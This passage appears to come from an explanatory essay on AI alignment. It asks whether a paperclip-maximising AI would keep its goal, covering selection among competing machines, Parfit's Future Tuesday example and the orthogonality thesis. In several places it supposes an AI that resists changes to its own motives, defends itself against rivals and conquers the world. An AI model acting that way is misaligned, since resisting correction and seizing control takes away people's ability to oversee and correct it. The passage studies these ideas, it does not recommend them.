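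According to the essay, a paperclip maximiser would have to keep its concept of a paperclip usable through large changes in its understanding of physics. It would have to reject changes that made its motives more adaptive, and keep treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering their "contingent, accidental origin". It would also have to defend itself against rivals that pursued intelligence and general capability directly. The essay argues that these requirements would put it at a disadvantage, so its rivals should win over time.

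Even a small disadvantage could matter in a long competition. Suppose machines that want clips and machines that want only to become more capable start with equal resources, and the first group's resources grow by 9% a year and the second's by 10%. The second group will have about 2.5 times as much after 100 years and about 96 times as much after 500. The essay doesn't estimate the actual disadvantage, which could be far smaller, since a clip machine can pursue science and better hardware as a means to more clips and may rarely need to consult its definition of a clip.

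Selection also doesn't give any individual machine a reason to change. A clip machine that foresaw these figures would try to copy its rivals' methods as long as this led to more clips. It might even adopt their goal if that were the only way to get any clips made, but it would do so because that option scored best on its clip function. Clip machines would become rare without any of them coming to see that clips are pointless.

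According to the essay, the strongest objection to its view is that a clip machine that defeated all its rivals early would no longer face much selection. The essay replies that this machine would still have to repair itself, control its successors and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, all of which would reward further intelligence. It adds, correctly, that an agent able to conquer the world would surely notice that training had produced its goal, but it doesn't explain why noticing this would weaken the goal.

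One reader doubted that selection favours intelligence, since ants thrive by being suited to their environment. The reader suggested that if agents could easily copy themselves and take useful mechanisms from one another, huge numbers of simple agents might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

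The essay also lists evidence that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep their exact training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. The experiments on reward-seeking and self-report described earlier don't test whether this happens. For now, the case that real agents would outgrow simple goals rests mainly on analogies with evolution and with people, whose interest in exploring the next valley grew into an interest in mapping the early universe.

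### Whether it would be fully rational to keep the goal

Some philosophers think that rationality involves more than pursuing one's goals effectively. Bostrom discusses an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future experiences in the normal way, except for pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the slightest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational even if the man plans perfectly. One could also call a machine irrational if it would turn everything into clips because of what happened to be in a building, even if it plans perfectly.

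If some reasons apply to every rational agent, whatever it wants, then the machine can judge its goal by a standard other than the clip function. A forum writer who believes in objective value argues that a mind millions of times more intelligent than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its goal. But after considering objections, the writer still gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of nearly 50%.

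That argument works only if there are objective facts about what is worth pursuing, a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and any agent that discovered them would act on them. Bostrom points out that even if fully rational agents would understand and act on such facts, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever other ability is needed to do so. His thesis is only about prediction and planning, which matter most for working out what a system will do.

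Even if all three claims were true, the email about the press could at most remove an excuse for making clips, if the machine had assumed that its designers had a good reason for choosing them. The machine's reason to stop would be that other things are worth more than clips, and this would be just as true if the designers had chosen clips after years of careful thought.
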